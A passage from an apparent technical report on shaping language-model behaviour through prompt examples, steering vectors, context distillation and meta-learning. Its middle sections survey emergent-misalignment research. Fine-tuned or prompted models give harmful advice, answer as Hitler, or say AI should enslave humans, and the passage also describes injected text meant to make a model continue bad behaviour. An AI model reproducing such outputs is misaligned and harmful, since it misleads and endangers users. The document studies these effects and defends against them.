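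Persona instructions have also had weak effects on recent models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) prompted models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act like human participants in an experiment on choosing what to learn. This did little to make their choices more human, and the small effects varied between models, so a model that adopts a person's voice may still not make decisions the way that person does.

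Requests about style were much easier to follow. In Jalal-Kamali's study, every model used the requested format on at least 18 of 20 items, compared with at most five when the prompt didn't ask for it. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may do better still. For a simple rule, such as putting the answer in the first sentence, an instruction alone may work so well that examples add almost nothing. The company should mainly test candour and flattery, which are harder to put into words.

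## When examples change more than was intended

Steering a model towards joy or anger also made it less truthful, but examples can have wider side effects. Eight examples of reckless advice led one model to give harmful answers about loneliness, and a list of harmless facts about a man's life led another model to answer as if it were him.

Few companies would choose such examples on purpose. But some systems assemble their prompts automatically from old conversations, search results and the output of other software, so text that nobody has read can end up beside the demonstrations.

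### Emergent misalignment after fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from examples of bad behaviour in one narrow domain. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that they had found it by accident. After fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to respond with insecure code, they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, and it answered "No".

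Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the journal version of the study, reports that GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after being fine-tuned on 6,000 coding tasks. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

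Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect requires training data with an underlying malicious intent. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) asked why a model would learn something so general from such narrow data. They found that a model can learn to misbehave in one domain only, but that general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is more stable under small changes to the model.

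All of this involved changing a model's weights. Betley and colleagues also tried to produce the effect with examples in the prompt, but could not.

### Narrow examples in a prompt

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) showed that narrow examples in a prompt can cause broader misalignment in Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models. After 16 examples, the models gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions between 1% and 24% of the time, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning before the answer did not reliably prevent the effect.

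The team attributes the misaligned answers to a conflict between two habits from training, staying safe and following the context. Models gave misaligned answers less often when instructed to put safety first, and more often when instructed to put the context first. Both results fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because an instruction to be safe would probably reduce harmful answers whatever their cause.

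### The same advice as demonstrations and as documents

A demonstration of bad advice exposes the model to harmful text and also suggests that the assistant should keep giving such advice. To separate these effects, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took eight pieces of bad advice about either money or extreme sports and presented them in two ways. In one version, each piece was an assistant's answer to a user's question. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents for the model to consult, without the users' questions.

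For each subject, the team drew ten separate sets of eight and followed each set with 64 test questions, which gave 640 replies per version. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps garbled text out of the count. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies. For some models, the team also used false beliefs in place of bad advice.

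| Model | Subject | As demonstrations | As documents | Replies per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Money | 30.6 | 0.6 | 640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extreme sports | 32.3 | 0.8 | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | Money | 10.9 | 0.0 | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5 | 0.0 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Money | 1.6 | 0.8 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2 | 0.0 | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 | Money; false beliefs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32 for each model |

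On Gemini, the demonstrations raised the rate by 30 points for money and by almost 32 for sports. One matched pair of replies answered someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, whereas after the documents it said the feeling was normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the local language.

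Some of the 64 questions touched on money, health or danger, where bad advice might carry over directly. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 questions with no such connection. The rates hardly changed: 28.6% and 1.1% for money, and 31.4% and 1.4% for sports. All ten sets of examples widened the gap in both subjects, so the result does not depend on one unlucky set. The size of the gap varied widely, from 11 to 41 points for money.

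The model judge seems to have been slightly lenient. Two people marked 320 of Gemini's replies without knowing which version of the prompt had produced them, and a third settled their few disagreements. The judge flagged 85% of the replies that people considered misaligned and about 1% of the others.

### What the framing reveals about the cause

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including layout, labels and whether they include the users' questions. To find out which difference mattered, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the same financial advice in eight forms. This table shows the percentage of misaligned replies for seven of them, out of 128 replies each.

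| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| A record of an assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| The same record, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0 |

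The harm depended mainly on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout was harmless once a label instructed the model not to treat the answers as its own, while documents became very harmful when they came with instructions to imitate them.

A request to continue did no damage when the text was sound. The team wrote safe documents of the same length as the harmful ones and combined both kinds with a neutral prompt and with the request to continue. They then calculated how much more the request mattered for harmful text than for safe text:

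interaction = (harmful, continue − harmful, neutral) − (safe, continue − safe, neutral)

Neither harmful text nor an invitation to continue was enough alone, but the combination was. For financial advice, the rate was 54.3% with both and 0% in the other three conditions, so the interaction was 54.3 points. For sports, the interaction was 52.9 points.

The Bayesian account from earlier in the report may explain this, since a demonstration is evidence about how the assistant behaves, while a document is mainly evidence about what somebody else wrote. The account also suggests why the misbehaviour spreads to other subjects. Eight reckless answers about money fit "this assistant is reckless about money" and "this assistant is reckless" equally well. They therefore leave the odds between the two unchanged, and the outcome depends on which kind of character was more common in the training text.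 People who give reckless advice on only one subject may well be rarer than people who give it on many.

Liu and colleagues accept that the effect may have a simpler explanation. A model that follows instructions well will imitate bad behaviour when prompted to, and a demonstration is an implicit request. They also looked for the effect inside gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, and found a direction in its activations that correlated with the harmful combination. But pushing the activations along that direction did not produce the misbehaviour, so the internal mechanism remains unknown.

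Similar cues matter in fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained base models on insecure code and found a misalignment rate of 58% when the chat format labelled the model as an assistant, but 6% when it labelled the model as a second user.

### Differences between models

Models also differed in how much the source of the examples affected them. Liu and colleagues put the bad financial advice either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and asked the model to continue in the same manner. Gemini's rate was 52% after the assistant turns and 45% after the tool output, while Grok's rates were 35% and 1%. Developers who merge every kind of text into one block therefore remove a distinction that protects some models.

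The zeros for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 are encouraging but rest on few replies. If the true rate of misaligned replies is p, the chance of finding none among n independent replies is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A test that finds nothing in n replies can rule out rates above roughly 3/n, because at that rate the chance of finding nothing is only about 5%. With 32 replies, that limit is about 9%, not far below the 10.9% the team measured for Grok. The result for Qwen3.5 also seems to conflict with that of Afonin and colleagues, who found that a Qwen model was among those affected, although the two teams may have used different versions. None of these experiments included the leading assistants of late 2026.

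Larger models were usually more susceptible in the first study, but two of the most capable models in the second showed no effect, so size does not fully explain susceptibility. How a model was safety-trained probably matters more, but neither study tested this by varying the training.

Long runs of bad examples can weaken a model's safety training, but more examples did not make Gemini misbehave more broadly in this test. Its rate of broad misbehaviour was about 40% with two, four or eight demonstrations of financial advice, 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The belief-dynamics formula predicts a steady rise, so it seems to leave out whatever makes a model refuse. Liu and colleagues used only one series of examples here, and the later examples may have differed from the first few in other ways. Still, a company can't assume that a prompt is safe just because it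 contains only a few examples.

### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

The examples so far contained bad advice, but Berczi, Kim and colleagues used only accurate, harmless statements in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions and answers about the private life of Adolf Hitler. No single answer identified him, and none expressed a political or ethical view.

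They then asked the model five questions about its identity, such as its name, and five unrelated ones from earlier work on emergent misalignment. They asked each question 20 times at each number of facts, and GPT-4o-mini scored the replies. With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. The share rose along an S-shaped curve, as the belief-dynamics formula predicts. The model's average alignment score on the five unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53.

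Those five questions were unusually sensitive. One was about what the model would do as ruler of the world, which makes a dictator's answer likely. On a wider set of 38 questions, which included daily life and science, the average fell only from about 91 to 74. The answers to many of these questions, especially those about AI and society, hardly depended on the persona.

The effect was weaker in other models. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity in about 90% of replies, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three open models.

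Three other datasets, containing questions and answers about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples. Earlier researchers had changed models' behaviour by fine-tuning them on the same material. Berczi and colleagues suggest that facts in a prompt can only evoke a character that the model learned well in training, and a list of dishes doesn't identify a particular character.

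Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide some support for this. They repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas. On average, the model adopted the identity in only 10% of replies after six facts and 50% after 32. The rate reached 80% to 100% for the more famous personas but stayed at zero for obscure ones. Five of the 15 were general types, such as a radio engineer of the 1930s, with no famous name for the model to identify. The figure of six facts therefore applies to someone extremely well known.

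Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models. Models identified as the person described more than 50% of the time after three to ten facts, and the amount of misalignment depended on who that person was. This would be expected if the model answers as the person it has inferred. Facts about a kind person should do little harm, although they could still lead the model to adopt that person's manner instead of the one a company chose.

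### Is this only role-play?

A reader who tried to reproduce the result objected that Llama's replies often showed that it had recognised the exercise. In one, it remarked that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a part and had not changed more deeply.

Berczi and colleagues largely agreed. They had seen the same replies, and wrote that adopting a persona from examples in a prompt "is largely role-play". But they argued that the model still takes on much of the character's typical behaviour, as it does after fine-tuning. They argued that the difference may be whether the model represents itself as acting. Their early experiments suggested that fine-tuned personas go deeper.

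Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple formula trained to distinguish true from false statements using the model's activations. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama to play historical figures raised scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods those figures would have believed. Facts and instructions in the prompt also left the model's representation of truth nearly unchanged. But in a version of Llama with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning, scores for false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

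The misaligned model was also more likely to defend a false claim when a user challenged it, doing so 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model fine-tuned to play a character. The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, and the two groups of falsehoods covered different topics. But the activations and the behaviour both suggest that a persona from a prompt is shallower than emergent misalignment from fine-tuning.

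*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with malicious demonstrations in the prompt. After fine-tuning, a model's answers were most harmful on questions that resembled its training data. The correlation between a question's distance from the data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Harmfulness did not decline with distance in four models that instead received eight malicious demonstrations in the prompt, where the correlation averaged +0.43. However, the team still measured distance from the fine-tuning data, which the prompted models had never processed, so the comparison can't show whether the effect of demonstrations fades on questions unlike the demonstrations themselves.

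Whether the model was playing a part makes no difference to a user who receives harmful advice, but it affects how easily a company can undo the damage, because a persona in the weights is harder to remove than one in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then put ordinary assistant replies in its prompt. When the model had been trained for two rounds, these replies recovered 68% of the lost alignment, but after five rounds they recovered only 14%.

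### Checking a harmless deployment

The company with the blunt assistant faces little risk, because its demonstrations, three short answers about rice, rent and a novel, contain no reckless advice and don't describe a famous villain. Still, the assistant could also be blunt on subjects where that would be callous, and a later editor could add worse examples.

A test of the finished prompt should therefore include questions unrelated to the examples, such as ones about a health worry, a quarrel between friends or a moral dilemma, along with a few requests the assistant should refuse. The company should report the results by subject, because averaging in many questions that the examples hardly affect can hide a serious problem in one area, as the wider set did for Llama. It should also score voice and values separately. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that models often adopted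 a persona's voice fully while their answers to questions about values hardly changed.

These questions need a baseline with the instruction but no examples, just as a test of the wanted trait does. Suppose the company asks 320 unrelated questions once with the examples and once without. Eight replies are harmful only with the examples, and two only without them. By the method given earlier for comparing two prompts, the difference is 6/320, or 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of √10/320, or 1.0 point. The difference is just under two standard errors, so the company should test more questions before it relies on the prompt. If none of the replies with the examples were harmful, the true rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 3/320, or about 1%.

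If software picks new examples for each request, the company should test many of the combinations that the software produces. The ten sets of financial advice differed widely, which shows how much can depend on the selection.

Text that the assistant should only consult needs a label marking it as evidence, and should stay separate from the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues tested such a label in Gemini's system prompt, using text designed to make the model continue its bad behaviour. Across four tests, 40% to 56% of replies were misaligned without the label, compared with none of the 105 replies in each test with it. In a separate check, the model could still use text with this kind of label, finding a code hidden there in all 64 attempts.

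The attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the label might do better. A label also can't correct the text itself, so the company still has to keep bad advice out of the material its assistant consults. When the team had Gemini answer questions from a collection in which half of the documents were harmful, 1.0% of its answers about money and 2.6% of its answers about sports were unsafe, even though the prompt presented the documents neutrally.

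## How to keep the effect without repeating the examples

A company whose examples pass these tests can leave them in the prompt if they are short. But hundreds of long examples are expensive, and caching doesn't free the space they take up in the context window.

A prompt's effect can fade as a conversation goes on, as URIAL's did on second turns. Engineers can instead use the examples once to compute a change to the model's activations or weights, then leave the examples out of the prompt.

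### Turning examples into a vector

The steering vectors described earlier come from pairs of contrasting replies, such as a plain and a flattering answer to the same question. For pair i, let hᵢ⁺ be the activations at one layer for the plain reply and hᵢ⁻ those for the flattering one. A good vector v should bring hᵢ⁻ + v close to hᵢ⁺ for every pair. The total squared error is

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ⁻ + v − hᵢ⁺‖²

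The error is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means that Σᵢ (hᵢ⁻ + v − hᵢ⁺) = 0. Solving for v with N pairs gives the difference of means:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ⁺ − (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ⁻

Anything the two replies have in common, such as the subject of the question, tends to cancel out in the subtraction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the first number rises with plainness and the second with length.

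| Question | Flattering reply | Plain reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4) | (5, 3) | (4, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 6) | (4, 2) | (2, −4) |
| 3 | (3, 5) | (6, 4) | (3, −1) |
| Average | (2, 5) | (5, 3) | (3, −2) |

The vector is (3, −2). Adding it to an activation of (2, 6) gives (5, 4), which is as plain as the average plain reply. The addition also shortens the answer, because the plain replies in these pairs happened to be shorter. At double strength the result is (8, 2), which is plainer than any of the examples. Activations this far from their usual range can produce garbled text.

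### COLD-Steer: simulating one step of training

The difference of means shows how two sets of activations differ, but not whether the difference affects what the model writes. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) instead estimates how the activations would change if the model were trained for one step on the examples.

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the wanted outputs. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. If G is the sum of the gradients for N examples, one training step of size η moves the weights the opposite way:

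θ′ = θ − (η/N) · G

Let Z(x; θ) be the activation for a new prompt x. The ideal steering vector is the change this step would cause in this activation, Z(x; θ′) − Z(x; θ). COLD-Steer estimates it in two ways.

The finite-difference variant shifts the weights by a tiny multiple of G, written ε, then measures the response and scales it up:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −[η / (εN)] · [Z(x; θ + εG) − Z(x; θ)]

This means running each new prompt through the model twice and storing G, which can be as large as the model itself.

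The kernel variant is cheaper. It uses the chain rule to split the effect of each example into two parts:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) · ∂Lᵢ/∂Zᵢ

The first part, k, measures how far a weight change from example i carries over to the new prompt. The second part is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to its own activation. Calculating k exactly takes a lot of compute, so Sharma and Trivedi set it to 1, which produces the same vector for every prompt. With one choice of loss, this vector is the difference of means.

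A model with a single weight illustrates the shortcut's error. Let the weight θ be 2, the activation Z be θ·x, and the loss be ½(Z − 5)². An example with x = 1 has a gradient of −3, so a gradient step of size 0.1 raises θ to 2.3. For a new prompt with x = 2, the activation then rises from 4 to 4.6, and the finite-difference variant recovers this change of 0.6. The kernel variant gives only 0.3, because it uses 1 for k when the true value is 2.

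Sharma and Trivedi tested both variants on two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. Each method learned from 50 pairs of wanted and unwanted answers. The table gives the average share of questions on which the model preferred the wanted answer.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62% | 49% |
| Difference of means | 72% | 53% |
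| Vector trained on the pairs | 69% | 57% |
| COLD-Steer, kernel | 63% | 49% |
| COLD-Steer, finite difference | 84% | 93% |

The finite-difference variant also worked when given only the wanted answers, averaging 79% on Llama and 84% on Qwen. The difference of means can't use such data because it needs contrasting answers as well.

The results were much weaker when the models wrote their own replies. A model judge scored Llama's replies out of 10 for the target behaviour, and finite-difference steering raised the average only from 2.9 to 3.5. Sharma and Trivedi suspect that examples of written replies would have worked better than multiple-choice ones, but they did not test this.

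The kernel variant did better at a different task, matching the range of opinions in a demographic group. With ten examples, it reduced the mismatch with Black respondents' answers from 2.43 to 0.86, on a measure where zero is a perfect match. The finite-difference variant was largely ineffective at this task, and the team could not explain why. An engineer would therefore have to test both variants.

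### Imitating a prompt or steering only its end

As described earlier, Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt affects some tokens far more than others, and trained small models to imitate this. Their method adds a vector v at a strength that depends on the activation h at each token:

h becomes h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Both w and b are learned in training. When w · h + b is negative, the method does not steer the token. To train it for a personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write 1,000 replies under prompts that requested the trait, and discarded replies that lacked it or were incoherent. They then adjusted v, w and b until the activations without the prompt resembled those with it. The version that performed best in comparison with prompting acts at every layer.

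Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, add an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, changing one token's activations can affect an attention head's output exactly as an extra prompt token would.

Across four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models and five tasks, this brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token, while reducing accuracy on general tests less. In one case, steering a single token made the model begin its reply with "Sorry", and it then continued to refuse without further steering. The method could also control the format of a final answer after long reasoning.

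Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the effect persists through the altered activations or through the text the model has already written. If it persists through the text, the company's blunt assistant may stay blunt to the end of a reply that opens with "No", but that opening may have little influence three questions later. The study did not test multi-turn conversations.

### What steering damages

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of 23 steering methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, including effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. No activation method expressed the wanted concepts more strongly than a prompt without also doing more damage overall.

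The next table gives results for the smaller model on scales from 0 to 2. "Other languages" is an average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in wanted concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
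| Imitation of a prompt, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The difference of means had the weakest effect in the table and damaged fluency most. In other languages, the steered replies still expressed the concept about as well as in English, but they were much less fluent and relevant. A company that tested a vector only in English would miss this drop in quality.

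The difference of means does have one advantage. It kept much of its effect with only a few training examples, while the imitation method needed more. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains. This is further evidence that the directions for different concepts overlap.

### Context distillation

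Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method at Anthropic, using base models with up to 52 billion weights. Two members of the team wrote 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Together these made a prompt of 4,600 words, or roughly 6,000 tokens, which took up most of the models' 8,192-token context window.

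The simplest alternative was to fine-tune the models on the conversations, but this has a different effect from putting them in the prompt. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list doesn't start by predicting 64, because it has learned that such lists are common, not that it is in the middle of one.

Askell and colleagues therefore trained each model to match its own prompted predictions. If C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the one in training, the loss is

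L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single token it is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

where v runs over the possible tokens. Suppose that the blunt assistant, with its prompt, begins a reply with "No" 60% of the time and "Great" 40% of the time. Without the prompt, the figures are 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.8), or 0.38. If training brings the unprompted model to 50% and 50%, it falls to 0.02, and it reaches zero when the two models agree.

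The prompt made the larger models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies. It improved their harmlessness scores even though none of its conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Distillation kept most of these benefits and reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. People comparing replies preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation may have lost a little quality.

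### A model that teaches its unprompted copy

Askell and colleagues trained on existing text. In newer methods, the model without the prompt, called the student, writes its own replies. At each point in those replies, a teacher, usually the same model with the prompt, calculates its probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

This lets the student learn from its own mistakes. If the student opens with "What a brave idea", the teacher's probabilities show how a plain assistant would continue from there. A student trained only on the teacher's replies would rarely see such an opening, so it would not learn to recover from one.

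Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used this method to train system prompts into a model's weights. Their loss reverses the order of the two distributions and averages over the tokens of the student's reply, y:

L(θ) = average over t of D_KL( p_θ(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_teacher(· | C, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The reversed order penalises the student heavily for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The table gives accuracy on 500 medical questions. "Older distillation" trains the student on the teacher's replies.

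| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

Both kinds of student model did better than the prompt they learned from. This may be partly because they trained for 50 rounds of 128 questions from the same source as the test. The prompts were also instructions that an optimiser had refined, not demonstrations.

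In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a demonstration answering each training question and an instruction to respond in its own way. With these in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in a test of choosing software tools rose from 42% to 100%. The demonstration contains the answer, so this gain is less impressive than it sounds. The teacher is useful mainly because it restates the answer in the model's usual manner. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

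Keeping a model close to its original version during training seems to protect what it already does well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that included no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its replies much shorter. Self-distillation instead raised its accuracy to 43.7%, and the replies kept most of their length. When the team taught a model three skills in turn, it retained the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning.

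The method's success depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven points with a 14-billion one, but did worse with a 3-billion one. It took about 2.5 times as much computing and four times as long. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text…", although they had received no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each reply in training largely fixed this.

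The company with the blunt assistant could use the same approach if it ran an open model. It would need many realistic user questions, but it wouldn't have to write more answers because the prompted assistant would act as the teacher. The trained model would also pick up any flaws in the prompted assistant's behaviour, including the habit of ending with advice, so the company should finish testing the prompt first. Most of the 2026 results measure accuracy, so Askell and colleagues' older experiment is still the closest evidence on manner.

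*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model can gradually become misaligned when it is repeatedly trained on its own outputs, even if the material is harmless. The company should therefore repeat its safety tests after every round of training.

### A brief update at test time

Test-time training updates a model's weights on a task's few examples, uses the updated model for that task, and then discards the update. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) store the update in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights.

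They got more training material from a few examples by leaving out one at a time. With the company's three demonstrations, the model would learn to produce the reply about the novel after seeing the rice and landlord examples, then the landlord reply after seeing the other two, and so on. The two examples shown can come in either order, which makes six training prompts.

Test-time training raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks, from 50.5% with ten examples in an ordinary prompt to 57.8%. The gains were larger on ARC, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 53.0%. On a sample of these puzzles, training on each example separately instead of using the leave-one-out format reduced the number solved by 38%.

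These scores date from 2024 and are far from current records, but the method is still useful for tasks unlike anything in a model's training. It doesn't shorten the prompt, because the updated model still receives the examples. It also requires a training run for every new task, which other researchers try to avoid by using networks that generate the adapter directly.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same data

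A model can generalise differently from material in its prompt than from the same material learned through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented facts. In one test, they gave the model descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name always first, then asked it to choose the name that matched a description. The model was nearly always right when the facts were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, because it then chose names that had come after descriptions in other training examples.

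Prompting also did better than fine-tuning on simple logical deductions, though the gap narrowed when the facts were part of a larger, consistent body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues then had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This largely closed the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model beat the prompted one.

Later studies are more favourable to fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages made of strings of symbols. They checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better than prompting on new strings from the language taught, and the two methods tied on other languages. Prompting results also varied more between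 models and changed with the choice of symbols.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model could use a fact in a new way, while Ghosh and colleagues mainly tested whether it could continue a pattern. Keeping a steady tone is closer to continuing a pattern, so fine-tuning may suit it well, but only with far more examples than a prompt needs.

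Prompting a model with examples and fine-tuning it on them can lead to different mistakes, even when the two methods are equally accurate. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers with made-up labels, using the same examples in the same order for both methods. Accuracy was similar, but the prompted model leaned towards a familiar rule based on which number was larger. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it gave every new pair the same label regardless of the numbers. Fine-tuning made the model's activations collapse into two groups, one for each label, and removed much of the other information about the inputs.

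### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the main options. The numbers of examples are those that researchers used, not proven minimums.

| Method | Examples | Extra cost of each request | Access required | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 3 to hundreds | Processing the examples, at a discount if cached | Ordinary API | Delete the text |
| Difference of means | A few to 72 contrasting pairs | Almost none | Activations | Stop adding the vector |
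| COLD-Steer, finite difference | 10 to 50 | A second pass through the model | Weights, gradients and activations | Stop adding the vector |
| Imitation of a prompt | 72 to about 1,000 replies | Very little | Activations, and a training run | Switch it off |
| Context distillation | Those in the prompt, plus thousands of unanswered questions or other text | None | Weights | Restore the old weights |
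| Self-distillation from demonstrations | One for each training question | None | Weights | Restore the old weights |
| Test-time training | 2 to 10 | The examples, plus a training run for each task | Weights | Discard the adapter |

The method in the first row is usually enough for three short demonstrations. Even a company that runs its own model should start with a prompt, because prompts are the quickest to change and generally do the least damage. Distillation makes sense once the prompt is long, well tested and unlikely to change. A vector is more useful when the strength of the effect has to vary, such as when some users want a blunter assistant than others.

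Whichever method the company chooses, it should keep the original examples. A steering vector or a set of distilled weights works only with the model it was made for, so the company will need the examples again when it replaces that model.

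## How to train a model to adapt from few examples

Meta-learning trains a model in advance to adapt from few examples, whereas the methods described so far start from a finished model. Meta-learning could suit a firm that runs an open model for hundreds of clients, each with its own house style and only a handful of examples.

### MAML step by step

MAML treats each task as one unit of training. For this firm, a task could be one client's style. The firm splits each client's examples into a support set, used to adapt the model, and a query set, used to test the adapted model. One round of training has five steps.

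1. Pick several tasks at random.
2. For each task i, start from the shared weights θ and take a small training step on the support set: θ′ᵢ = θ − α · ∇L_support,i(θ)
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights θ′ᵢ on the query set.
4. Change the shared weights in the direction that would have lowered the query losses: θ ← θ − β · ∇_θ Σᵢ L_query,i(θ′ᵢ)
5. Discard the adapted weights and return to step 1.

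∇ is the gradient, and α and β are step sizes. Step 2 is the inner update and step 4 is the outer update. Because the query examples differ from the support examples, the outer update favours starting weights that generalise after a small step. After training, the firm adapts the model to a new client by running only the inner update on that client's few examples.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman of OpenAI showed why meta-learning differs from ordinary training in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018). Each of their tasks is to reproduce a sine wave with a random height and horizontal shift. The average of all these waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained on them jointly learns to output a flat line, which matches none of them. A network trained with MAML also starts out with nearly flat output, but it reproduces the right wave after brief training on ten points. Finn and colleagues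 found that it could fill in half of a wave when all the points came from the other half.

### A case with one weight

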